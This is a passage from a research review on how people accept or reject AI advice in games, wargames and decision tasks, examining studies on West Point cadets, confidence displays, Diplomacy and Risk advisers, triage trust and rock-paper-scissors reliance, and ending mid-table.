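Kahn and colleagues measured how often people followed wrong AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were an estimated 18.2% and 8.3%, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants. The two pairs of figures are consistent, since the AI was wrong about half the time. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

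The difference between the cadets and the public may be larger than it looks. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If each group's first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, the cadets gave up a correct answer in roughly 11% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it, and the public in roughly 35%.

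Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, and that this algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful, because many of the people counted as averse must have been right already and had no reason to change their answer. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and about four in nine rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,560 trials with advice. The analysis covers 1,592 trials, so it must include those where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. The AI was right in about 800 of the 1,592, and Kahn and colleagues count 718 of those as aversion because the participant did not switch.

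The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice, but very little evidence about whether either group unreasonably rejected correct advice.

### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably explain the cadets' results, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the cadets can expect to use such systems in combat.

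Three years separate the two surveys, and many people first used a chatbot in that time, so differences in the results may partly reflect the timing. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft by its wings and tail does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is sound about the ability to do the task, but the experiment measured how people treat an AI's advice. As for the second, they attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the tools that appeared after 2022.

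The cadets also came from one selective American institution, while the public came from nine countries. Cadets were more likely to be male (72% against 43%) and to have studied science or engineering (59% against 36%). The difference in practice scores may matter most. With two possible answers, the public's 52% is about what guessing would produce, so many of them may never have learned to do the task. Someone who is guessing should take advice from almost anyone, tested or not. The public's indifference to the label could therefore come from difficulty recognising aircraft and have little to do with attitudes to AI.

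The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and familiarity with it, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less often than the public. This suggests that practice scores don't explain the whole difference, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. No adjustment can remove the effect of the date, because every cadet answered in 2025 and every member of the public in 2022. Training, selection, the passage of time or a combination of these could explain the results. A survey of civilian students in 2025 would have separated the effect of time from the other two.

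### Percentages and frequencies

"Extensively tested" is vague and applies to every recommendation. A figure for each recommendation should be more useful, since it can warn the player about particular cases. In the skin-cancer experiment, Cao and colleagues asked 50 people without medical training to judge the 15 images, first alone and then with the AI's answer. One group saw no confidence figure, one saw the program's original percentage, and one saw the corrected percentage. A fourth group saw the corrected figure as a frequency, for instance that the AI would call 72 out of 100 similar images benign and be right about 51 of them.

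Only the frequency made people more likely to switch when the AI was more confident. Switching was unrelated to the AI's confidence when people saw either of the percentages or no figure. People who saw the frequency did not report understanding it any better than the others did.

None of the displays reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with a participant's correct first answer, people switched to the AI's answer in 44% of cases with no figure, 50% with the original percentage, 61% with the corrected percentage and 57% with the frequency. These differences are not statistically significant, and because each rate is based on only about 20 cases, the experiment could not have detected a moderate benefit or harm.

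Across the four groups combined, the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer 375 times and was right in 289 of those cases, or 77%. Participants switched to the AI's answer 53% of the time both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they showed no sign of being able to tell which advice to take. They ended up with 194 correct answers in these cases, compared with the 289 they would have had by always switching.

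The confidence figures were part of the problem. Most participants had correctly judged two of the three images that the AI got wrong, but the AI's original confidence in its wrong answers on those two was 94% and 82%. A player who sensibly gives more weight to confident advice will be misled by a confident mistake, whatever format the confidence is shown in.

Even a confidence figure that singles out the doubtful cases may not improve decisions, because the player may find the same cases hard. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people followed the AI more when it was more confident, as they should, but made no better decisions overall. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so they could not improve on its doubtful answers.

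### Bars, dots and faded icons

Military researchers have concentrated on graphical displays, which a player can take in while watching a moving target. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested two of these displays on 36 US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29. A figure walked towards the soldier down a city street, and the soldier had to decide from its camouflage whether it was friendly or an enemy. A box always marked the figure, and in some blocks of trials a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed how likely the figure was to be an enemy. This estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

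The researchers expected the estimate to improve accuracy, and the dots to work best because people can count them. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. The estimates did change which mistakes soldiers made about distant figures in clear camouflage. With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy. When they did, they were wrong about 18% of the time, compared with about 33% with the dots.

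Gardony and colleagues attribute the loss of caution to greater trust in the estimate when the target was hard to see. Relying more on the program is sensible when a soldier can't see well, but here it seems to have led soldiers to mistake more friendly figures for enemies. The evidence is weak because the ranges of plausible values for 18% and 33% overlap considerably. Soldiers kept their usual caution with nearby figures, whichever display they used.

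Results were more encouraging in a missile-defence game. Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, had players decide whether to destroy objects that were moving towards a city and could be missiles or harmless birds and planes. One group saw a solid icon for each object's most likely identity. For a second group, the icon became more transparent as that identity became less certain. For a third, its transparency showed the probability that the object was a missile. A fourth group could switch between these displays, and some players also saw the probabilities as numbers.

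Players did best when they could change the display themselves, and adding numbers made little difference. Players who could see the probabilities in any form also fired earlier, when objects were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. Firing earlier leaves time for a second shot but destroys more harmless planes, so whether it helps depends on how the game scores missing a missile and shooting down a harmless plane.

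The game's display showed uncertainty about a fact, the object's identity, and no adviser recommended when to fire. Gardony and colleagues' threat estimate also left the decision to the player, although a row of nine filled dots comes close to a recommendation. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) mention an earlier radar-identification task in which degraded or blended icons also improved performance. They point out that both the task and the display were spatial. That may be why faded icons work on a map, and it gives little reason to expect them to work for a political judgement, such as whether an ally will close its airspace.

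Players do not always feel helped by such displays. *Visually supported reasoning under uncertain conditions* (Riveiro, 2016) compared novice and expert air traffic operators identifying threatening targets. None of the novices reported that the uncertainty displays made them more confident. A display meant to show uncertainty can lower confidence and still be working as intended.

### Ranges and hedged wording

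Chen and colleagues found that drivers trusted scheduling software more when it showed a range of possible earnings instead of a single estimate. They had expected the range to reduce trust by making error visible. In their test, 51 drivers used the software repeatedly. Some saw a single estimate, while others saw an average with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, set so that a tenth of past earnings fell below the range and a tenth above it. One version also described the estimate as what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, without promising that sum to the reader. This hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the software even when their trust in it was low.

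A single estimate is almost always off by some amount, while a range is wrong only when the result falls outside it. Drivers may therefore have seen fewer apparent errors with ranges, which matters because visible errors can damage trust. Their willingness to rely on a schedule does not show that the schedule was good. A wargame adviser that gave very wide ranges would rarely be wrong, but it would be of little use to someone planning a convoy.

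Language models can also hedge in ordinary sentences. Poelitz and colleagues tested whether this helps people catch mistakes, using recordings of the puzzle game. They had 210 people in Britain take the part of the human partner, who describes a piece but normally cannot see the one the AI picks. The AI had picked the right piece in only about 36% of the moves. For each move, participants chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one version of the messages:

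| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the AI reported most uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants accepted almost everything and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A plain description of the piece expressed no uncertainty but still helped a good deal, because participants could compare it with what they had asked for. This fits the finding that explanations help most when they make advice easy to check.

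Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them to about half of the wrong moves and to none of the right ones. People then told right moves from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board. No real adviser could hedge this way, because that requires knowing which answers are wrong.

The realistic version placed hedges where the AI's own reported belief was most spread out. Of the 42 moves it marked, 29 (69%) were wrong. Marking moves at random would have done almost as well, since about 64% of all the moves were wrong. People accepted 49% of the right moves that carried a hedge, compared with 87% when the same moves had none. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that the program left unmarked (62% against 56%). That increase is small enough to be chance, but it is what one would expect if people take the absence of a hedge as reassurance.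 Overall, these hedges did not help people tell right moves from wrong ones any better than the description alone.

The participants were judging recordings, so their choices had no consequences and they couldn't ask questions, as a live partner could have. The AI also rarely asked questions. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the moves with three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

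The models' reported uncertainty rose steadily as the human's instructions became vaguer. But it hardly changed when the researchers filled the board with pieces resembling the right one, although errors rose from 19% to 50%. The models often moved most of their belief to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. An adviser with the same weakness could ask a sensible question about a vague order to "hit the convoy", and then confidently pick the wrong one of two similar convoys.

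## How do a player's skill and preferences affect what is accepted?

Experienced players usually accept less advice than beginners, and people tend to trust an adviser more when it agrees with them. Neither pattern shows whether the advice was good, because experts may reject advice because they know better or because they are overconfident, and an adviser that agrees with a player may be making the same mistake.

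### Novices and veterans in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. A player wins by holding more than half of the territories called supply centres. Players write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time, so they spend much of each turn negotiating, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

Cicero, a program from 2022, can play Diplomacy and negotiate in ordinary language. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned it into an adviser called PHOLUS, which suggests the moves and messages Cicero would choose in the player's position. PHOLUS recalculates its advice whenever the player sends a message, so the suggested moves may change after a player controlling Austria asks Italy to join an attack on Turkey. It also infers the player's intentions from the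 moves they have entered and suggests messages to match.

The researchers ran 12 games with 41 players. Each game lasted about three hours and was played by two to five people and Cicero. The novices had never played and did not know the rules, while the veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments. In every ten-minute turn, the researchers randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

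| | Suggested moves | Accepted | Suggested messages | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

Novices accepted suggested moves at about five times the veterans' rate, and suggested messages at nearly twice the rate. Players who said they knew the restaurant game better also accepted less advice. The West Point cadets were better than the public at identifying aircraft and changed fewer answers.

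The Diplomacy acceptance rates probably understate how much advice players used. A player can carry out only one set of moves per turn, but every message they send can produce new suggestions. Elsewhere, Gu and colleagues count 333 individual moves suggested to novices, in 134 sets, instead of 872. They do not explain the difference, but the larger figure could include suggestions recalculated after each message. If so, a player who sent many messages would have a lower acceptance rate than one who sent few and followed the advice just as often.

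Veterans may also have had less to learn from the advice. In a survey after the games, they said it often matched their own moves. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, found something similar when they asked 90 people to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Participants who knew nothing about the dust storms and satellite positions changed their answer to match the adviser's more often than those who knew about them. But final agreement averaged about 90% however much people knew, because the first answers of better-informed participants had matched the adviser's more often. The adviser in that experiment was always right.

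We do not know how often the veterans in Diplomacy were right to reject Cicero's advice, because Gu and colleagues did not score whether each piece of advice was right. Cicero won eight of the 12 games, so its moves were usually strong and veterans may have rejected some good ones. But a move that works well for Cicero is part of Cicero's plan, and a player with a different plan may do better without it, just as club players did better without a chess engine's best move when they could not follow it up.

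### When a player accepts part of the advice

A Diplomacy player moves several units each turn and may follow the advice for only some of them. To measure this, Gu and colleagues calculate agreement, the share of the player's moves that also appear in the advice:

agreement = number of moves in both sets / number of moves the player makes.

They also record equivalence, which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose PHOLUS suggests moves for four armies, and the player makes three of them but sends the fourth army elsewhere. Agreement is 75% and equivalence is 0. If the player makes all four suggested moves on the next turn, average agreement over the two turns is 87.5% and average equivalence is 50%.

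Agreement counts every move equally, which can be misleading. In Diplomacy, an attack often needs support from a second army. If the player sends that army elsewhere, the attack may fail even though agreement is still 75%.

At the start of a turn, novices' moves averaged 80% agreement and 46% equivalence with the advice. By the end, agreement had fallen by 10% and equivalence by 8%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the novices' first ideas were already close to the advice, and that the novices did not follow it blindly.

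Other explanations fit the same figures. The researchers asked players to enter moves before they began negotiating, but it is unclear whether novices had seen the advice by then. If they had, the 80% may include moves they copied. The later fall could also have come from changes in the advice. If a novice copied the first suggestions and never looked again, their moves would match the advice less once PHOLUS recalculated it.

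### Can advice help a player who rejects it?

Gu and colleagues argue that advice can help even if players do not follow it. Some players rewrote the suggested messages. For example, PHOLUS suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", a proposal that both sides move into the same territory to keep each other out, and the player sent the same proposal in a full sentence. A program that compares the meaning of texts rated the two messages' similarity at 0.74 out of 1. Many other pairs also scored highly, so counting only exact copies would miss much of the advice's influence.

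Advice can also contribute to a plan that neither the player nor the AI had at first. In one example, an Austrian player was considering an attack in the Balkans, while PHOLUS recommended a defensive opening. The player ended up allying with Italy against Turkey and keeping a unit back in case Russia attacked.

In other cases the player did well by doing something other than what was suggested. A player controlling Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. PHOLUS suggested messages to Russia that feigned ignorance and shifted the blame. The player ignored them, asked Turkey for military support, and held Warsaw. Reading the suggestions may have prompted this better idea, but the player may equally have had it already.

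The researchers compared how many supply centres players gained or lost per turn with each type of advice, adjusting for the player's country and experience and for how many turns had passed. Having no advice lowered the predicted result by about 0.05 centres a turn, or about one centre over 20 turns, which is roughly the length of a whole game. Suggested moves raised the predicted result slightly, and suggested moves and messages together raised it most.

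This comparison cannot isolate the benefit of rejected advice, because the turns with advice include those in which players accepted it. Players who received only suggested messages rejected more than nine in ten of them and did slightly worse, which counts against the idea that reading advice is generally useful even when players reject it.

Randomising the advice every turn lets us compare the same person's play with and without it. But a player who gets no advice this turn can still follow a plan from the last one, which would make advice look less useful than it is. The study includes 1,070 player turns, but turns in the same game depend on one another, and a single betrayal can decide every later turn. Twelve games are therefore too few to establish an effect as small as 0.05 centres.

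The results for novices are more striking but no more certain. In five games where novices received both suggested moves and messages, only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more centres than they started with. Typically three or four of the seven players are eliminated. If each game had one novice with an even chance of elimination, at most one of the five would be eliminated 19% of the time by luck. The experiment also had no novices who played whole games without advice.

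### When the adviser attacks an ally

PHOLUS sometimes recommended moves that contradicted what the player was trying to do. A player might express interest in an alliance with another country and then see advice to make hostile moves against it. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice served Cicero's intentions more than the player's. Those intentions come from moves that are best for one country, so the advice would be less useful to players willing to give up some immediate gain for an alliance. In the survey, players complained that the advice was short-sighted in complex situations and didn't account for how allies could work together.

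Recalculating after every message did not solve this problem. PHOLUS could respond to the text of an offer to Italy without treating the alliance as a goal for the rest of the game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) found a related weakness in Cicero, which can win most games but has not mastered communication and persuasion, including keeping its messages consistent with its actions.

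A Diplomacy player who rejects advice to attack an ally may be showing good judgement, even if the attack would gain a territory. But the advice could also be right, since allies in the game often betray each other and it may be better to attack first. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the player wanted and whether the alliance would have lasted.

### One strategy or several in Risk

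In *Towards the design of user-centric strategy recommendation systems for collaborative Human–AI tasks* (2024), Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues tested how many strategies an adviser should offer. Their experiment at Georgia Tech used Risk, a board game in which players deploy troops and try to conquer every territory.

Sixty people, aged 18 to 31, answered three questions about what they would do in imaginary game situations. Each question had two possible answers, giving eight combinations, and the researchers had written a strategy for each combination. Each strategy set the importance of six goals and included rules such as how many troops a country needs for its defence.

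The researchers divided participants into four groups. The first group saw only the strategy that matched their answers. The second saw three similar strategies, the third saw three that included an opposing one, and the last saw all eight. Participants could watch a program play the first two turns of each strategy.

People rated the single strategy as statistically significantly more usable than the three similar ones. It also scored higher than the diverse set and the full list, but not significantly. The number and variety of strategies did not significantly affect how intelligent people thought the system was or how much work they found the task. The three similar strategies may have been the least attractive because people had to read all three but gained little choice.

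Dodeja and colleagues also asked people how they would like to receive recommendations in general. Older participants more strongly preferred a single strategy. The researchers suggest that older people may be more confident in their own strategies, although the oldest participant was only 31. People who liked diverse strategies tended to dislike similar ones, and those who felt the recommendations fitted them were more open to diverse options.

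The results for personality are less clear. More conscientious people found the recommendations more usable overall, and more agreeable people reported a higher workload. According to the paper's discussion, conscientious people were also less keen on a single strategy, but its summary of the statistical results lists only age as a significant influence on that preference. This evidence does not yet justify giving conscientious officers more options.

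The experiment cannot show whether people preferred the format that would help them play best, because nobody used the recommended strategies in a game. The researchers showed only two turns of each strategy so that participants would judge how well it suited them rather than whether it won.

In a negotiation game described in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and only 19% preferred one that negotiated on their behalf, although the second produced the largest gains. People may value control enough to accept a worse result. A designer who chooses a format by asking players what they like could therefore choose one that helps them less.

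### Agreement and trust in medical triage

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, studied whether people's trust in an AI depends on its agreeing with them about medical triage, deciding which casualties to treat first. The 263 participants, civilians without medical training, chose between two casualties, then saw what an AI had supposedly decided in a similar case with different details. The AI made either the equivalent choice or the opposite one, and participants rated how much they trusted it. Some saw an explanation automatically, some could open one with a button, and some had none.

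People who had the button trusted the AI more when it had made the same choice as they had, with 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating. People without explanations gave somewhat lower ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Smith and colleagues' results are too uncertain to show whether explanations help more when people agree or disagree with the AI. They report that explanations helped most when people already agreed, but their tests of whether agreement changed the effect of explanations were far from significant. They also found "no clear support" for the hypothesis that trust is highest when people both agree with the AI and see an explanation. The estimated effect was actually larger when people disagreed. Showing an explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5 when people disagreed with the AI, and by about 1.1 when they agreed.

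The study also measured trust but not acceptance, because participants never received a recommendation that they could follow or reject. It shows that people prefer an AI that decides as they do, but it can't show whether they are right to, because the cases had no agreed correct answer.

The study was part of In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports another test of the idea in the same programme, with 64 military medical staff. The researchers measured participants' priorities, such as how much they favoured casualties from their own unit, and then showed them decisions by AIs with matching or different priorities. Participants tended to trust the AI more when its priorities were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about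 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Participants willing to delegate chose the matched AI over a standard one in 85% of forced choices.

Players may accept an AI more readily when it matches their preferences more closely, even if its decisions are no better. If a medic gives too much priority to casualties from their own unit, an AI that copies this preference will repeat the error, and the medic may trust it more as a result.

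### Asking for goals

The most direct way to fit advice to a player's aims is to ask what they are. Gu and colleagues propose improving PHOLUS, an adviser for Diplomacy, by letting the player state a broad intention, such as allying with Germany to defeat Austria, and then searching only for moves that serve it. A stated alliance would work best as a rule that the program may not break without warning the player, because otherwise the program could abandon the alliance for a large enough gain.

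But people do not always know or accurately describe what they want. Before their main experiment, Dodeja and colleagues checked whether their three questions identified the strategy that suited each person. Twelve people rated the fit of the recommended strategy at 5.4 out of 7 on average. Three others saw both the recommended strategy and one that was almost its opposite, and they rated the recommended one at 6.3 and the opposite one at 5.4 too. Five more people saw the two side by side and rated the opposite one higher.

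The questions worked better after the researchers recruited people with strategy game experience and had them explain their answers before seeing any recommendation. Fifteen people then rated the recommended strategy 5.2 on average and the opposite one 3.9. An adviser could likewise ask players to explain and confirm their goals before it recommends anything. Beginners may still struggle, since someone who has never played Risk can hardly know whether they prefer to defend a few countries or attack many.

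### Inferring goals from past moves

An adviser can also infer a player's aims from what the player does. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a game about searching a town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a drone estimated the danger, and an adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. The robot protected the player but took about 15 seconds to deploy. A player who entered without it lost five points of health if a gunman was inside.

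The adviser scored each option as

score = −(weight on health × health lost) − (weight on time × time lost).

The player's weights for health and time added up to 1. The adviser began with a range of possible weights and updated the probability of each one after every choice the player made. A player who sent the robot into fairly safe buildings probably cared more about health, while one who entered dangerous buildings alone probably cared more about time.

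An adviser that infers players' aims from their choices has to allow for those who accept advice out of trust, and it will learn little about someone who accepts nearly everything. Suppose a player is equally likely to be cautious or bold. At a certain site, a cautious player would choose the robot 90% of the time and a bold one 30%. Both follow a recommendation out of trust 80% of the time and otherwise use their own judgement. If the adviser recommends the robot, the cautious player will accept 98% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) and the bold one 86% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). Acceptance therefore raises the chance that the player is cautious from 50% to only 53%. A refusal is much more informative, because cautious players refuse 2% of the time and bold ones 14%. After a refusal, there is an 88% chance that the player is bold.

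Bhat and colleagues ran the game with 24 students, starting the adviser with no useful information about their preferences. Students followed an average of 35.6 of its 40 recommendations when it adopted the preference weights it inferred, and about 28 when it kept its own fixed weights. Adopting the inferred weights also raised trust and reduced frustration, but it did not significantly improve results, even though the researchers scored the results by each student's stated priorities.

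*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), by the same researchers, offers a likely explanation. The students usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and they behaved much the same whichever version they used. Acceptance rose from about 70% to 89% largely because the adviser had learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. This is the problem of agreement without influence, produced here by a program designed to please the player.

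In another experiment with 30 students, the adviser started with a good estimate of their weights based on earlier players. Students followed about 36 of its 40 recommendations whether or not it adapted to them. They reported being less willing to rely on the adaptive version than on one that did not learn their weights, perhaps because small changes made it less predictable. A sensible default may be enough if most players want roughly the same thing.

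A player's past moves reflect mistakes as well as preferences. A novice who enters a dangerous building alone may value speed, or may have misread a drone's warning. If the program treats a mistake as a preference, it will recommend repeating it. This risk is greatest for beginners, who are also most likely to accept the advice.

### Letting the player set the weights

A third approach lets players set how much weight to give risk, losses and time. Suppose a convoy can reach a besieged town by a coast road or a mountain road. The program gives each plan a penalty from 0 to 10 on each measure, multiplies each penalty by the player's weight for that measure, and adds up the results. It then recommends the plan with the lower total.

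| | Risk of failure | Losses | Time | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Mountain road | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

With the first set of weights, the program recommends the coast road. If the player lowers the weight on time from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the weight on losses by the same amount, the program recommends the mountain road. The plans tie when time has a weight of 0.34 and losses 0.36. The program should show the player this point, because few commanders could say whether time deserves a weight of 0.33 or 0.35.

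The effect of the weights also depends on the scale used for the penalties. If a designer decided that delays were half as serious and changed the time penalties to 1 and 4, the original weights would favour the mountain road by 3.7 to 4.3, and the recommendation would change without any action by the player. A clearer interface might ask how many hours of delay the player would accept to save one truck, and calculate the weights from the answer.

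The player's preferences may not be the right ones to use. A staff officer in a wargame is supposed to serve the commander's aims, and Bhat and colleagues point out that a person's own values may not be the best for the task. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) considers a simulated weapon system that weighs protecting its own forces against keeping a strike proportionate. The paper compares three ways of setting the weights and suggests collecting human judgements before the simulations. In a wargame, a commander could set the weights in advance so that a player under pressure could not quietly change them to justify a favourite plan.

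### Does fitted advice only confirm what players think?

Advice fitted to players may only confirm what they already believe. The town-search experiment by Bhat and colleagues supports this concern, since the adviser became more popular by bringing its advice closer to players' preferences but did not significantly improve their results. In Diplomacy, an adviser that stopped suggesting attacks on an ally might also stop warning that the ally was about to attack. The player would probably trust the adviser more, even though it no longer gave the most valuable advice.

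An adviser that matches a player's preferences too closely may still lose the player's trust. In simulations by Bhat and colleagues, extremely cautious players lost trust in an equally cautious adviser when threats were rare. The simulated players judged the adviser by what they found inside each building, and it kept recommending the robot for buildings that turned out to be empty.

An adviser can share a player's goals and still suggest different ways to reach them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found some evidence that people want such advice. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for work. When choosing whom to ask for advice, people most often picked the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of their likely decision.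 They picked it 40% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than the adviser that matched both their values and their likely decision.

That preference weakened when people considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and 38% wanted none of the advisers to act on their behalf. People may welcome a challenge only when they make the decision themselves. Park and colleagues did not test whether the opposing advice changed anyone's mind or led to better choices.

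Dodeja and colleagues found a link between a good fit and openness to diverse strategies, which also weakly supports the reply. A good fit may have made people more willing to consider alternatives, or some people may like most of what they see.

For the convoy, an adviser could recommend the road that best fits the player's priorities, show the other road next to it, and explain how those priorities would have to change for the other road to be better. It could also look for a third route that fits the same priorities but works differently, such as a landing by sea. A player who cares about speed would then see an alternative that is also fast, and would find it harder to dismiss than a plan designed for someone with other priorities.

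A plan listed only because it is unusual may be bad. The program in the wildfire game avoided this by offering only actions that scored within a set margin of the best. An adviser could apply the same test first and then pick, from the plans that pass, those that differ most from one another.

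## What happens to trust when the adviser errs during a game?

Players tend to follow an adviser less after its advice has failed and more after it has succeeded. Adjusting this way is sensible in principle, but one game provides little evidence of how good an adviser is. When several decisions or several advisers contribute to a defeat, players may also correct for the wrong one.

### Why a few results are weak evidence

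Suppose an adviser is right either 60% or 80% of the time, and the player thinks the two equally likely. If four of its first five recommendations are right, the chance that its accuracy is 80% rises from 50% to only 61%. If seven of the first ten are right, the chance is 48%, so the player has learned almost nothing about which accuracy is correct.

In a wargame, the player often sees only whether a move succeeded, and good advice can fail through bad luck. Suppose right advice succeeds 70% of the time and wrong advice 40%. The better adviser's recommendations will then succeed in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4) and the weaker one's in 58%. The table shows how often a player would misidentify the adviser, even when making the best possible guess:

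| Recommendations seen | Player sees whether each was right | Player sees only success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 45% |
| 10 | 24% | 42% |
| 50 | 6% | 33% |

A player with no evidence would be wrong 50% of the time. To be wrong only 5% of the time, a player would need about 55 recommendations in the first case and about 700 in the second.

Results may also come many turns later, after other decisions have affected them. A player who rejects advice seldom learns what it would have achieved. In this example, there is a 13% chance that the better adviser's first two recommendations both fail. A player who then stops taking its advice may never learn that the failures were just bad luck.

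Reacting more strongly to an adviser's error than to its success is not necessarily a bias. For example, a player may think the adviser is equally likely to be one that is right 80% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. If the player can see whether the advice was right, one error lowers the chance that this is the better adviser from 50% to 33%, while one success raises it only to 57%. The difference matters only if it would change the player's decision. With two options, a player who is right 55% of the time without advice should follow either adviser, even after a few errors.

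### Learning depends on seeing the right answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn from an adviser's record. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them from a language model. Some students had a conversation with the model and others saw a one-line hint. The model recommended either the right answer on all of the first four questions or the wrong answer on all four. The fifth was a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model always recommended the wrong answer.

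Half of the groups saw the right answer after each question. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer on the fifth:

| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, right answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, right answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, right answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, right answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

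The adviser's record made a significant difference only when students saw the right answers. In that case, a good record made them more likely to abandon a correct answer when the adviser erred.

Visible errors did not always stop people from following the adviser either. In an earlier experiment, students saw the adviser get four questions wrong before a last question that they were unsure about, and 61% still adopted its answer. That answer was correct about half the time, so some of them were right to adopt it.

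When students received no feedback, they followed the always-right and always-wrong advisers equally often, about 90% of the time. Yet in a questionnaire they rated the always-wrong adviser as making more errors. They had apparently noticed some of its errors but had not acted on them.

Most wargames give players partial feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin showing that people with limited feedback fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on the AI too much or too little.

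### The rock-paper-scissors experiment

In rock-paper-scissors, feedback is immediate and complete, because a player who sees the opponent's move knows how every option would have done. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 176 people played four sets of 50 rounds. They played the first two sets without advice, against a person and then against an algorithm. The order of the last two sets varied. In one, a randomly chosen half received advice and played against the other half. In the other, everyone received advice and played against an algorithm.

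In each advised round, players made a first choice, saw the recommendation, and then kept their choice or switched. They had 12 seconds to choose and earned €2 for a win and €1 for a draw in a few randomly selected rounds.

The adviser looked for patterns in the opponent's moves, such as people's tendency to repeat a winning choice and change a losing one. Against human opponents, consistently following the advice raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. Over 50 rounds, that is about two more wins and two fewer losses, which few players would notice.

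Players rejected the advice in 50.2% of the rounds where it contradicted their first choice. They scored an average of 50.13 points, where 50 is a tie, so they gained almost nothing from having an adviser. The half of players who rejected less advice outscored their opponents, while the other half scored lower than theirs. This suggests that players underused the advice, but the two halves may have differed in other ways, since players chose how much advice to accept.

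The more often the advice would have lost in the first 20 rounds, the more often players rejected it later (a correlation of 0.31). Errors in the first five or ten rounds alone had no clearly significant effect, but players who saw more winning advice in just the first five rounds rejected less of it afterwards (a correlation of −0.29). The accuracy of players' own first choices made no significant difference.

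Some of this reaction may have been reasonable, because an adviser that predicted a particular opponent badly for 20 rounds might well keep doing so. Players as a group did not return to the advice later in the game. They rejected 33.8% of all recommendations in the first 25 rounds and 36.6% in the last 25, and the gap between players who rejected few recommendations and those who rejected many widened.

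### How players judged the adviser and themselves

Gill and colleagues also examined how the result of one round affected the next. The table shows how often players rejected the next recommendation:

| | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had accepted the advice | 21% | 28% | 33% |
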